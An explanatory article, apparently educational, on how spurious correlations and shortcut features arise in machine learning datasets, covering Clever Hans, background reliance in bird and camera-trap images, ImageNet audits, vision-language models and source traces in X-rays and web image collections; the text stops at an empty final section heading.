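# Spurious correlations in collected datasets: how unintended predictive features arise and why they are so common

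## What makes a predictive feature spurious

A spurious correlation is a statistical association in a dataset between the answer a model should learn to give and a property of the input that has nothing to do with the task. Models are usually trained on many examples labeled with the right answers, and they learn whatever distinguishes one answer from another. Suppose a dataset contains X-rays from several hospitals, and the hospital that treats most of the pneumonia patients also puts a metal marker in the corner of its X-rays. The marker then predicts pneumonia, even if nobody intended it to. A model that relies on the marker will do well on new X-rays from the same hospitals but badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

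### Clever Hans and the tank story

Psychologists encountered this problem well before there were computers. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar, tapping out its answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran his own tests, which he describes in *Clever Hans*.

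Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of the 49 tests where he was shown a number that no person present could see, and in 98% of the 42 tests where the questioner knew it. For arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total. Large blinders had the same effect. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could.

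Hans needed to see the questioner's head. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and when the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little. Hans started tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cues on purpose. When he asked for three plus four but stayed bent over until the count reached fourteen, Hans tapped fourteen. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. They showed that the question made no difference to Hans's tapping, which the blinders had already shown to depend on the cue.

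Machine learning has a similar story that is much less well documented. In the usual telling, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on a new batch. Someone eventually noticed that the tank pictures had all been taken on sunny days and the pictures of empty woods on cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects tellings going back to 1992, found no primary source for any of them. The tellings disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the sun shone on the tanks or on the empty woods. In Marvin Minsky's version, the difference was in how the two rolls of film had been developed, not in the weather. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a legend in their 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus retold it without that word in a book the same year.

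Less of the story is documented. Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall built a system in the early 1960s that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their preprocessing removed absolute brightness, so it is hard to see how the system could have sorted pictures by sunshine. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in 2013 that about half a century earlier, after a talk on tank detection, he had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Apparently nobody checked. The essay suggests that people began to repeat Fredkin's question as fact. This seems plausible, but it is a guess, and so is the link between the talk he attended and Kanal and Randall's work.

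The tank story therefore provides no evidence. The essay also takes the shortage of real examples as a sign that such failures are uncommon in practice, which is much harder to accept. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) list many such failures from vision, language and medicine, and argue that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for the same mistake.

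### Features, shortcuts and confounders

Suppose a model must classify the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird. The correct answer attached to each photograph is its *label*. A *feature* is any property of the input that a model could detect, such as webbed feet, blue pixels along the bottom edge, a photographer's signature, or the nature reserve where the picture was taken. The *core features* are the ones the designers intend to determine the answer, which here are features of the bird's body. A *spurious feature*, such as the water behind the bird, predicts the label in the collected data but is irrelevant to the intended task.

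The association in the data between the water and the label is the *spurious correlation*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule a model has learned that relies on a spurious feature, such as "if there is water, answer waterbird". A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model never uses.

A *confounder* is a common cause of both a feature and the label, which makes the two correlate although neither affects the other. David Steinmann and colleagues illustrate this with the waterbird example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). A bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and whether people count it as a waterbird, so the build is the confounder that makes lakes and the label "waterbird" correlate. Many machine learning papers call the water itself the confounder, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. They also note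 that shortcuts can arise without a confounder. If A causes B and B causes C, then C predicts B well until something else interferes with C.

There is a formal version too. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and call the label y. In terms of probabilities, their two conditions come to this:

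- in training, P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)
- in deployment, P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

During training, the spurious part of an input carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it no longer does during deployment. For example, if reeds hide half of a heron, the visible half leaves some doubt about what the animal is. The lake behind it reduces that doubt in the training photographs, but not in the photographs the model is given after deployment.

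This definition is precise but narrower than the everyday meaning of "spurious". If the bird's body determined the label in every photograph, the background would add no information, and the first condition would fail. The background would then not count as spurious, even for a model that relied only on the lake. Under the second condition, whether a feature is spurious depends on where people use the model. The background still helps on photographs from the same lakes, so by this definition it isn't spurious there.

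Other definitions use different criteria. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to occur with more than one label, so a water background would count only if some landbirds also appeared on water. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious. They seem right, because the problem would be worse if every waterbird in the collection sat on water. Some researchers who work on language data go further and call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious.

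Most papers never define "spurious", and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (May 2026) noted that the field still had no unified formal definition. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed a sample of the literature to find why authors implicitly object to these correlations. The objection was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data in 44% of the papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it is harmful in 28%, and that a human would not use it in 18% (a paper could count under several headings). These objections often apply to the same correlation, but not always. A water background is irrelevant to what a duck is, but it generalises rather well as a predictor because ducks live on water.

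### The task decides which features are spurious

Relevance to the task is the most useful of these criteria for understanding where spurious features come from. It also means that no feature is spurious in itself. If the aim were to sort the same photographs, with the same labels, by habitat, the lake would be the core feature and the webbed feet would be the spurious one. Steinmann and colleagues reverse the two roles in the same way.

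Therefore, no statistic computed from the data alone can identify the spurious features. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured mutual information, the amount that knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label, in RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Features of the actors' expressions and superficial visual features of the recordings were about equally informative. Since this measurement doesn't distinguish the features the task is about from the others, a person has to specify them, and the training procedure usually has no way to use that information. For example, a model is given photographs labeled "waterbird" but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird.

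### World-induced and sampling-induced correlations

Steinmann and colleagues classify spurious correlations by origin. A correlation is *world-induced* if it exists in the world that the dataset samples. For example, waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a perfectly representative collection of photographs would show a correlation between waterbirds and water. A correlation is *sampling-induced* if it arises because the dataset is a distorted sample. If all the waterbird pictures came from one photographer who signs her work, and the landbird pictures came from people who don't, the signature would predict the label only in that collection.

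Most sampling-induced correlations are accidental, but some are deliberate. An attacker may tamper with training data, a company may mark a model to prove ownership, and researchers sometimes build a correlation into a dataset to test whether a model relies on it.

The two origins call for different remedies. Pictures from more photographers would dilute the signature. More pictures of ducks, even in a carefully drawn sample, would mostly bring in more water. A collector has to break that link by seeking out ducks on dry land, which makes the sample deliberately unrepresentative. More data from the same source helps in neither case, which fits the observation by Geirhos and colleagues that scaling up a dataset by orders of magnitude does not eliminate opportunities for shortcuts.

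A correlation in a dataset can come partly from the world and partly from how the data was collected. Suppose waterbirds are on water in 80% of sightings, and photographers who like reflections raise that share to 95% in the collection. The photographers' preference accounts for only the additional 15 percentage points.

### Average error and the i.i.d. test set

An invented dataset, similar in idea to the research benchmark Waterbirds, contains 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. In it, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A rule that uses only the background gets 950 photographs right and 50 wrong.

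Standard training looks for the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. Written out, it minimises

L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ is one of the n inputs, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer. Ye and colleagues point out that this optimisation takes no account of the spurious attribute. The formula rewards a correct answer equally whether it came from the bird or from the lake.

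Now suppose that some birds are distant or blurred, so that a rule based only on the body is right 92% of the time. It makes 80 mistakes, compared with 50 for the background rule. A learner could use both rules, but if their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 122 photographs, and the background rule is right on 76 of those and the body rule on 46. The learner therefore makes the fewest mistakes by following the background rule whenever the two disagree. The optimisation has not failed, because the shortcut is the best available answer to the problem the engineers actually posed.

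The usual safeguard is to hold some examples back from training and score the model on them. If these examples come from the same process as the training data, they form an *i.i.d. test set* (short for "independent and identically distributed"). Such a set is good for detecting when a model has merely memorised its training examples. However, the overall score can't reveal that a model relies on the background rule, because the held-out photographs contain the same lakes in the same proportions. The problem appears only under a *distribution shift*, a change between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

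| Test photographs | Background rule | Body rule |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d.: 95% of each kind on its usual background | 95% | 92% |
| Background independent of species | 50% | 92% |
| Pairing reversed: 5% on the usual background | 5% | 92% |

On the i.i.d. test, the rule that nobody wanted comes out ahead.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three pass the i.i.d. test, so passing it cannot show which one the network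 learned. Similarly, Hans's public performances could not show how he got his answers as long as every new questioner knew the answer.

An i.i.d. test set can reveal the failure if someone labels the backgrounds. About 5% of the photographs show a bird against the "wrong" background, and the background rule misclassifies all of them. The rule's average accuracy is therefore 95%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, is 0%. However, someone has to suspect the background first, and if the correlation in the collection were perfect, the test set would contain no such photographs.

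A drop in accuracy after a shift doesn't prove a shortcut either, since fog would hurt even a model that looks only at the bird. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), on detectors of faked speech, distinguishes the symptom of a shortcut, which is failure under new conditions, from its diagnosis, which requires changing the suspect feature while leaving the relevant content alone. Pfungst did much the same when he stayed bent over until the horse had tapped fourteen times.

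Tanaka and colleagues found a setting where this kind of test is unusually clean, because the irrelevant information can be identified mathematically. Their model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest value of a function. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale without changing that order doesn't affect their behaviour. A model with all 59 features of the function scored an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems, where 1 would be perfect prediction, but 0.23 on stretched ones. A second model, limited to features that stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 on both, so its advantage showed only on the stretched problems.

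## Features that accompany the label in the world

In the search problems of Tanaka and colleagues, the mathematics determined which information was irrelevant, but nothing comparable exists for photographs. Cows stand in pastures, fire hydrants stand beside roads, and hummingbirds hover at feeders. These correlations are world-induced, so they exist before anybody builds a dataset.

These correlations arise from different causal relationships. A duck's build suits it to water, so the kind of bird influences the background. A garden feeder attracts hummingbirds, so the background influences which bird appears. A hydrant and a road don't affect each other, but a town installs both when it lays out a street, which makes the town's planning a confounder. The training data contains only the resulting pairs, such as grass with the label "cow" and feeders with the label "hummingbird", so the correlation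 looks the same whichever way the causes run. Knowing the causes does help in guessing when a correlation will fail. If a farmer takes a cow to the beach, the background changes but the correct label is still "cow", so grass no longer predicts it.

Photographers' habits also create regularities. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, note that people favour subjects that are well lit, in focus and in the middle of the frame. People also tend to photograph beetles from very close and buses from across the street, so an object's size and angle in the image can help predict its label. Pose can matter too. A network that Beery and colleagues tested mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84, though one mistake can't show how much pose matters in general.

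They also gave a commercial recognition service three pictures of cows. It recognised the cows in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence. The other two pictures showed cows on a beach, and the service's top five labels included "mammal" for one and no animal for the other. Three pictures are weak evidence, but the researchers also ran a proper experiment.

### Familiar and unfamiliar camera sites

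Biologists leave camera traps in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them without a photographer present. Each camera stays put, so its background hardly changes. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 photographs of 15 kinds of animal from 20 such sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on photographs taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days, then tested it on photographs from odd-numbered days at the same ten sites and on photographs from nine new sites. The network misidentified 19% of the animals at the original sites and 41% at the new ones.

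Each site has its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the hillside can narrow down which animals are likely to appear there. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it is unlikely that the new sites simply had animals that were harder to identify.

The researchers then cropped the photographs to a box around the animal and trained again. Errors fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. The gap halved, from 22 percentage points to about 11, as one would expect if the surroundings caused many of the extra errors at new sites. But the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Some background remains inside the box, and lighting and camera type also differ between sites, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to background. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input,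 which would help even if the background had no effect.

Training on more photographs from the same places helped very little at new sites. Accuracy there was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The network needed about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the error rate at new sites that it reached with 500 at familiar ones.

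Locating an animal transferred to new sites much better than naming it. When the detector could use the whole burst of pictures from each triggering, it did about equally well at old and new sites. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed using a general detector to find animals in any region, then training a classifier on a small set of local labeled pictures to name them. The problem is still open, and *WildIng* (2026) uses the photographs from the Southwest, along with others from the Serengeti, to test recognition across regions.

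### Foregrounds and backgrounds in ImageNet

Camera sites differ in many ways at once, so to isolate the effect of the background, researchers have to change it and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They sorted some of the classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The results below are for ResNet-50, a common network design.

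| Test pictures | Trained on the nine groups | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a different background from its own group | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random group | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Cutting and pasting itself does damage, which is why the second row is lower than the first. The fair measure of a misleading background's effect is therefore the difference between the second and third rows, which is 14 points for the network trained on the nine groups and 6 for the one trained on all of ImageNet. Across all the designs, including ResNet-50, the difference ranged from 13 to 22 points with training on the nine groups and from 6 to 14 with training on all of ImageNet.

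Xiao and colleagues trained networks on image backgrounds alone. These networks classified about 40 to 50% of images correctly, even when tested on unaltered photographs, compared with 11% for random guessing. A little of this signal comes from framing. A network trained only on cut-out objects still scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed, apparently because the patch left by the object revealed its size.

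The researchers also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network assign the picture to the background's group. Because they were searching for failures, this figure is weak evidence of how often a network will fail in ordinary use. They also estimated that a network needed the background to get about 35% of the unaltered pictures right. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because it counts pictures that the network got wrong after the cutting and pasting.

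More accurate networks were better at guessing from backgrounds alone, but misleading backgrounds also hurt them less. Nobody has fully explained why training on all of ImageNet helped. Finer classes narrowed the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds by only 2.3 points, and more pictures of the same classes made no noticeable difference. Training on randomly assigned backgrounds raised accuracy on mismatched pictures by 17 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs.

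The mismatch between an object and its background can also vary in degree. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 real scenes from which they had removed the original object, and ranked the pairings from closely related to unrelated. All 35 networks they tested tended to do worse as the pairings became less related. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairings than for the most closely related. The trend remained after they controlled for the size and position of the object. On black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs.

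Some scenes, mostly ones with people or human-made surroundings, had the opposite effect, and the networks did better when the object was out of place. The measure of relatedness also came from trained image classifiers. Measures from networks trained without labels showed the same decline, but distances based on word meanings did not. The trend therefore applies to relatedness as measured by image classifiers, which may not match what a person would call related.

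### Audits of ImageNet classes

These experiments lump all backgrounds together. How many classes have a particular spurious feature that a network relies on, and what are those features?

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for spurious features inside a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. They chose this kind of network because its internal units often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units that contributed most to the network's answer. Five crowd workers judged each unit after seeing the pictures that activated it most, heat maps of where it responded, and altered versions that exaggerated whatever it responded to. A unit counted as spurious if most of the workers thought it responded to the background or to a separate object.

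The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. The researchers had selected classes with especially high or low accuracy, so this share may not hold for ImageNet as a whole. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the audit to all 1,000 classes and found at least one spurious feature in 357. The workers judged one unit that responded to mountains spurious for the ibex, the marmot and skis, but core for volcanoes and valleys.

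A unit that responds to water may still have little effect on a network's final answer. Singla and Feizi measured how much different regions of a picture matter by adding mild noise to one region at a time. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 95.4% on the class "drake" (a male duck). Noise on core regions such as the bird's head lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points, while noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered it by at least 41.5. The network therefore relied heavily on the water to recognise the duck, as in the textbook example of a waterbird identified by its lake.

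Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature *harmful* if it makes a network predict the class when the object is absent. For each class, they found the main ways in which the network's internal responses varied among the training pictures, since these often pick out a subgroup, such as hummingbirds at feeders. They then altered a plain grey image to strengthen each response. If the resulting image showed a feeder with no bird, and the network confidently called it a hummingbird, they flagged the feature as possibly harmful. One researcher reviewed ten candidates for every class and a second person checked the finds. The two agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

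Researchers collected real photographs that showed the feature without the object, and found many that four different networks misclassified in the same way. The networks labeled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. A feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and partly visible in another 15%, so a feature can mislead a network even if it is missing from most of the training pictures in a class.

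The two totals, 357 classes and 233, are compatible because the second audit had stricter criteria. Neither count is complete, and the first audit missed the hummingbird feeder. Both audits started from features that a particular network had learned, so they would miss any correlation that the network ignored. They also relied on pictures of the feature, so they are poorly suited to finding features that have no particular location in the image.

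Neuhaus and colleagues also checked whether broader training data helps. They scored each network on how reliably it gave real members of a class a higher probability than the misleading pictures, with 1 as a perfect score. One design scored 0.850 after training on ImageNet alone, and 0.917 if it had first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. The larger version has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so those cues should have stopped being spurious. Networks that had first trained on two billion captioned web images scored 0.879 and 0.912. The test is deliberately hard, because the researchers chose misleading pictures that had fooled at least two of four networks.

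### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words, might do better because they have read a great deal about what a fire hydrant is. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them. For each kind of object, GPT-4 listed things that usually appear with it, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they contained each of those things. The researchers then asked the models whether the object was in the picture and compared their answers for photographs at the two ends of the ranking. The results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, were as follows.

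| Model | Object there, usual cue there: "yes" | Object there, cue missing: "yes" | Object absent, cue there: "yes" | Both absent: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The models' recognition rate was 10 to 20 points lower when the usual cue was missing. When the cue appeared without the object, they reported the object about 5 to 23 times as often as when both were absent. On a set of ImageNet classes, recognition fell by 7 to 18 points without the cue.

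There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. First, for each object the researchers reported the cue with the largest effect, so a typical cue would matter less, although the effects were larger than chance selection would produce. Second, the photographs were natural, so a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or darker than one on a street, and those differences could contribute to the model overlooking it. The pasted objects used by Bersch and colleagues are less affected by this second problem. Their 35 networks included CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, and it showed the same decline as the rest.

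Hosseini and colleagues also warn against using their figures to rank the models, so the smaller loss for Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, isn't good evidence of progress. All five models are fairly small, so these results don't show how much the largest current systems depend on context.

Telling the model to ignore the background did not reliably close the gap, nor did asking for a description first, taking a vote over several phrasings, or naming the misleading cue outright. A simple classifier that used only the output of the part of a model that processes images showed a gap similar in size to Qwen2-VL's. This suggests that much of the problem arises before the language part of the model, which would explain why better instructions help so little.

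### Context as evidence

Relying on these features is not necessarily a fault. A duck-shaped blur on a lake probably is a duck, and a person would say so too. Xiao and colleagues accept that people use backgrounds, and that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. Singla and colleagues give the example of a lit match, whose glare can hide the matchstick and leave the flame as the best evidence.

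The objection is right that context is evidence, but evidence has a proper weight. In the invented bird collection, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds were on water, so a water background favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the body and background give independent evidence once the species is known, the odds multiply:

odds of waterbird = (odds from the body) × (odds from the background)

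Suppose a water background favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1, and a blurred shape favours "landbird" by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 2 for "waterbird", so it is sensible to follow the background. If the view is clear and the body favours "landbird" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are about 53 to 1 for "landbird", and the water should not change the answer. A model that uses context properly relies on it when the object is hard to make out, but follows the object when the view is clear.

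The feeder pictures are weaker evidence of this behavior than they look, because a standard ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 classes and "bird feeder" isn't among them, so "hummingbird" may be the most reasonable choice. But some of the pictures showed bees on a feeder, and the networks still classified them as "hummingbird" even though "bee" is one of the classes. The vision-language models provide stronger evidence because they could have answered "no". Llama-3.2 reported a fire hydrant about seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one. Some increase would be reasonable if the pictures were too poor to tell, but poor picture quality is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

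It is harder to establish whether people make the same mistakes less often. Xiao and colleagues think that models rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pictures rather than measuring it.

Even a model that weighed every feature correctly would make mistakes in a new location, because the 19 to 1 ratio is specific to the place where the photographs were taken. At a lake where landbirds come to drink as often as waterbirds do, the ratio is 1 to 1, so the water is not evidence for either kind of bird, and the blurred shape is probably a landbird. The model cannot detect this change in the ratio from the picture.

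Context helps when the setting stays the same and the view of the object is poor, so a biologist with one permanent camera would lose accuracy by ignoring context. Context fails at new sites and for objects in unusual surroundings, and ecologists often care most about those rare sightings. The setting can also change in front of a permanent camera. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because the vegetation and the mix of animals at each site changed with the seasons, which made the task harder when the photographs were split at a single date.

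## Features that reveal where the data came from

At the camera-trap sites in the Southwest, a familiar hillside could help a network guess the animal. The same thing can happen when someone pools data from several sources, each source leaves a recognisable trace in its examples, and the label is more common in some sources than in others. The trace then predicts the label in the pooled data, even if it is unrelated to the label within any one source.

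Data can carry a trace of its source, such as a hospital's style of marker on an X-ray, a photographer's copyright line, the compression a website applies to its pictures, or the noise of a particular camera. People notice some of these traces and miss others. The source is a confounder because it determines both the trace and, through the patients it admits or the subjects it photographs, how often each label occurs. Such correlations are mostly sampling-induced, since choosing different sources would produce different ones.

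### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each contribute X-rays of 1,000 patients. At hospital A, which treats serious cases, 30% of the patients have the disease. At hospital B, which does routine screening, 2% do. The pooled dataset has 320 sick patients, 300 of them from A, and 1,680 healthy ones, 700 of them from A. Now suppose a useless diagnostic score gives every patient from A a 1 and every patient from B a 0.

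Medical studies usually grade such scores by *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. There are 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 such pairs here.

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
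| A | B | 294,000 | correct |
| A | A | 210,000 | tie |
| B | B | 19,600 | tie |
| B | A | 14,000 | wrong |

AUC = (294,000 + ½ × 229,600) / 537,600 ≈ 0.76

Within either hospital, all patients get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. The AUC on the pooled data looks respectable, but the prediction doesn't help a doctor at A or B, who already knows which hospital the patient is in.

The same calculation has a shorter form for any two sources:

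AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of sick patients who come from A − share of healthy patients who come from A)

If both hospitals have the same disease rate, the two shares are equal and the AUC is 0.5. If all the sick patients come from A and all the healthy ones from B, the AUC is 1.

A trained network would combine evidence of which hospital an X-ray came from with evidence from the lungs. The odds of disease are 3 to 7 at A and 1 to 49 at B, so they are 21 times as high at A. As with the lake behind the bird, the hospital is sound evidence as long as the X-rays keep coming from the same two hospitals. If a third hospital uses the same machine as A but has B's disease rate, a network that treats its X-rays as coming from A will overstate the odds of disease there by a factor of 21. An i.i.d. test set drawn from A and B would not reveal this error.

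### How well networks recognise a source

The example assumes that a network can tell the hospitals apart. Researchers test how easily a model can distinguish data sources by training it with the source as the label. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, did this with twelve well-known image collections and called the game Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each collection. It identified the right collection for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

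Some of the classifier's success is unsurprising, because one collection might contain street scenes and another single objects. But it also identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% by chance, when given only cut-out cars from five of the collections. Side views were especially common in one collection, and racing cars in ImageNet.

These differences made classifiers perform worse on collections they weren't trained on. When Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars, the average precision (a score out of 100) was 53.4 on a classifier's own collection and 27.5 on the others. The drop was only 7% for a classifier trained on a collection called PASCAL, but 73% for one trained on Caltech-101.

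Later collections were far larger and came from all over the web, but networks could still tell them apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of naming a picture's source with three of them: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider internet. A modern network named the source of 84.7% of new pictures, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labeled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a network with about 7,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 27 million in the main one, reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He divided a single collection into three at random. Networks could memorise which picture was in which part, but on new pictures they did no better than chance.

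It is less clear what the networks were recognising. Liu and He thought the networks used more than low-level traces such as those left by compression, because accuracy stayed fairly high when they blurred the pictures or added noise, and was still 68.4% when they shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) followed up by comparing the concepts and objects in such collections.

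Saleknia and Sabokrou disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). They noticed that the original pictures differ in size from one collection to the next. Before training, researchers resize every picture to a standard 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. To test whether these patterns matter, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures that were originally 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp. Three networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were originally 640 pixels wide, a typical size in CC, the networks assigned 493 to 571 to CC. When the researchers shrank real pictures to 112 pixels and enlarged them again before training, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

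They also tried to measure content alone by sorting the pictures into three groups by similarity, using DINOv2, a network trained without labels whose output mostly reflects what a picture shows. The groups matched the three collections for only 47% of the pictures.

The textures are good evidence that networks use resizing patterns. The 47% is weaker evidence that the content hardly differs, because grouping pictures by similarity finds the largest divisions among them, which might separate people from landscapes rather than Flickr pictures from the rest. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 output identified the right collection 67% of the time. Shrinking pictures to 32 pixels should also destroy most of the fine patterns, yet Liu and He's network still did twice as well as chance. Content and processing probably both contribute, in unknown proportions. A model learning to predict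 something else could use either one to tell where a picture came from.

### Compression and camera settings

Networks pick up these traces even when they aren't trained to identify the source. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers altered the compression, sharpening or size of ImageNet pictures, mostly in ways that are hard to see, then trained a simple classifier to identify the alteration from the encoder's numbers. For encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80% for all three alterations, even with six levels of compression to tell apart.

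Cameras left a weaker trace. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph so that a classifier couldn't infer the camera from the subject. The classifier, using features the caption-trained encoders extracted from what remained, identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and more than 30% with some encoders. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

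Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders retain information about how a photograph was taken because it helps to predict the labels or captions. They looked at about 40 million pictures with camera data in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. Photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because the photographers stand further away. Photographs of birds and kitchens also differ in exposure time.

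To test whether such correlations have an effect, the researchers recompressed all of ImageNet and correlated each class with its own compression setting, varying the correlation from none to complete. The stronger the correlation, the more a network trained on those images relied on compression to name the object. With no correlation, the network's output revealed almost nothing about compression. When the correlation was strong, the output also revealed more about how much an image had been resized and the make of the camera, which the researchers had not correlated with anything. This suggests that the networks had learned to respond to fine pixel patterns in general.

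The natural associations are much weaker than most of the artificial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression and class is only 0.047 in the standard ImageNet, and a network trained on it was only mildly sensitive to compression. Stojnić and colleagues reduced the sensitivity further by blurring training pictures, shifting their colours and turning some of them grey. The effect therefore appears to be real but small for ordinary photographs.

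Chest X-rays can reveal which hospital they came from. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital or hospital system. A network given only an 8 × 8 pixel square from the middle of an X-ray identified the right collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of networks trained only to detect a disease. This classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that had contributed nothing to the networks' training data. The same features gave only 70 to 80% accuracy on the disease.

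### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

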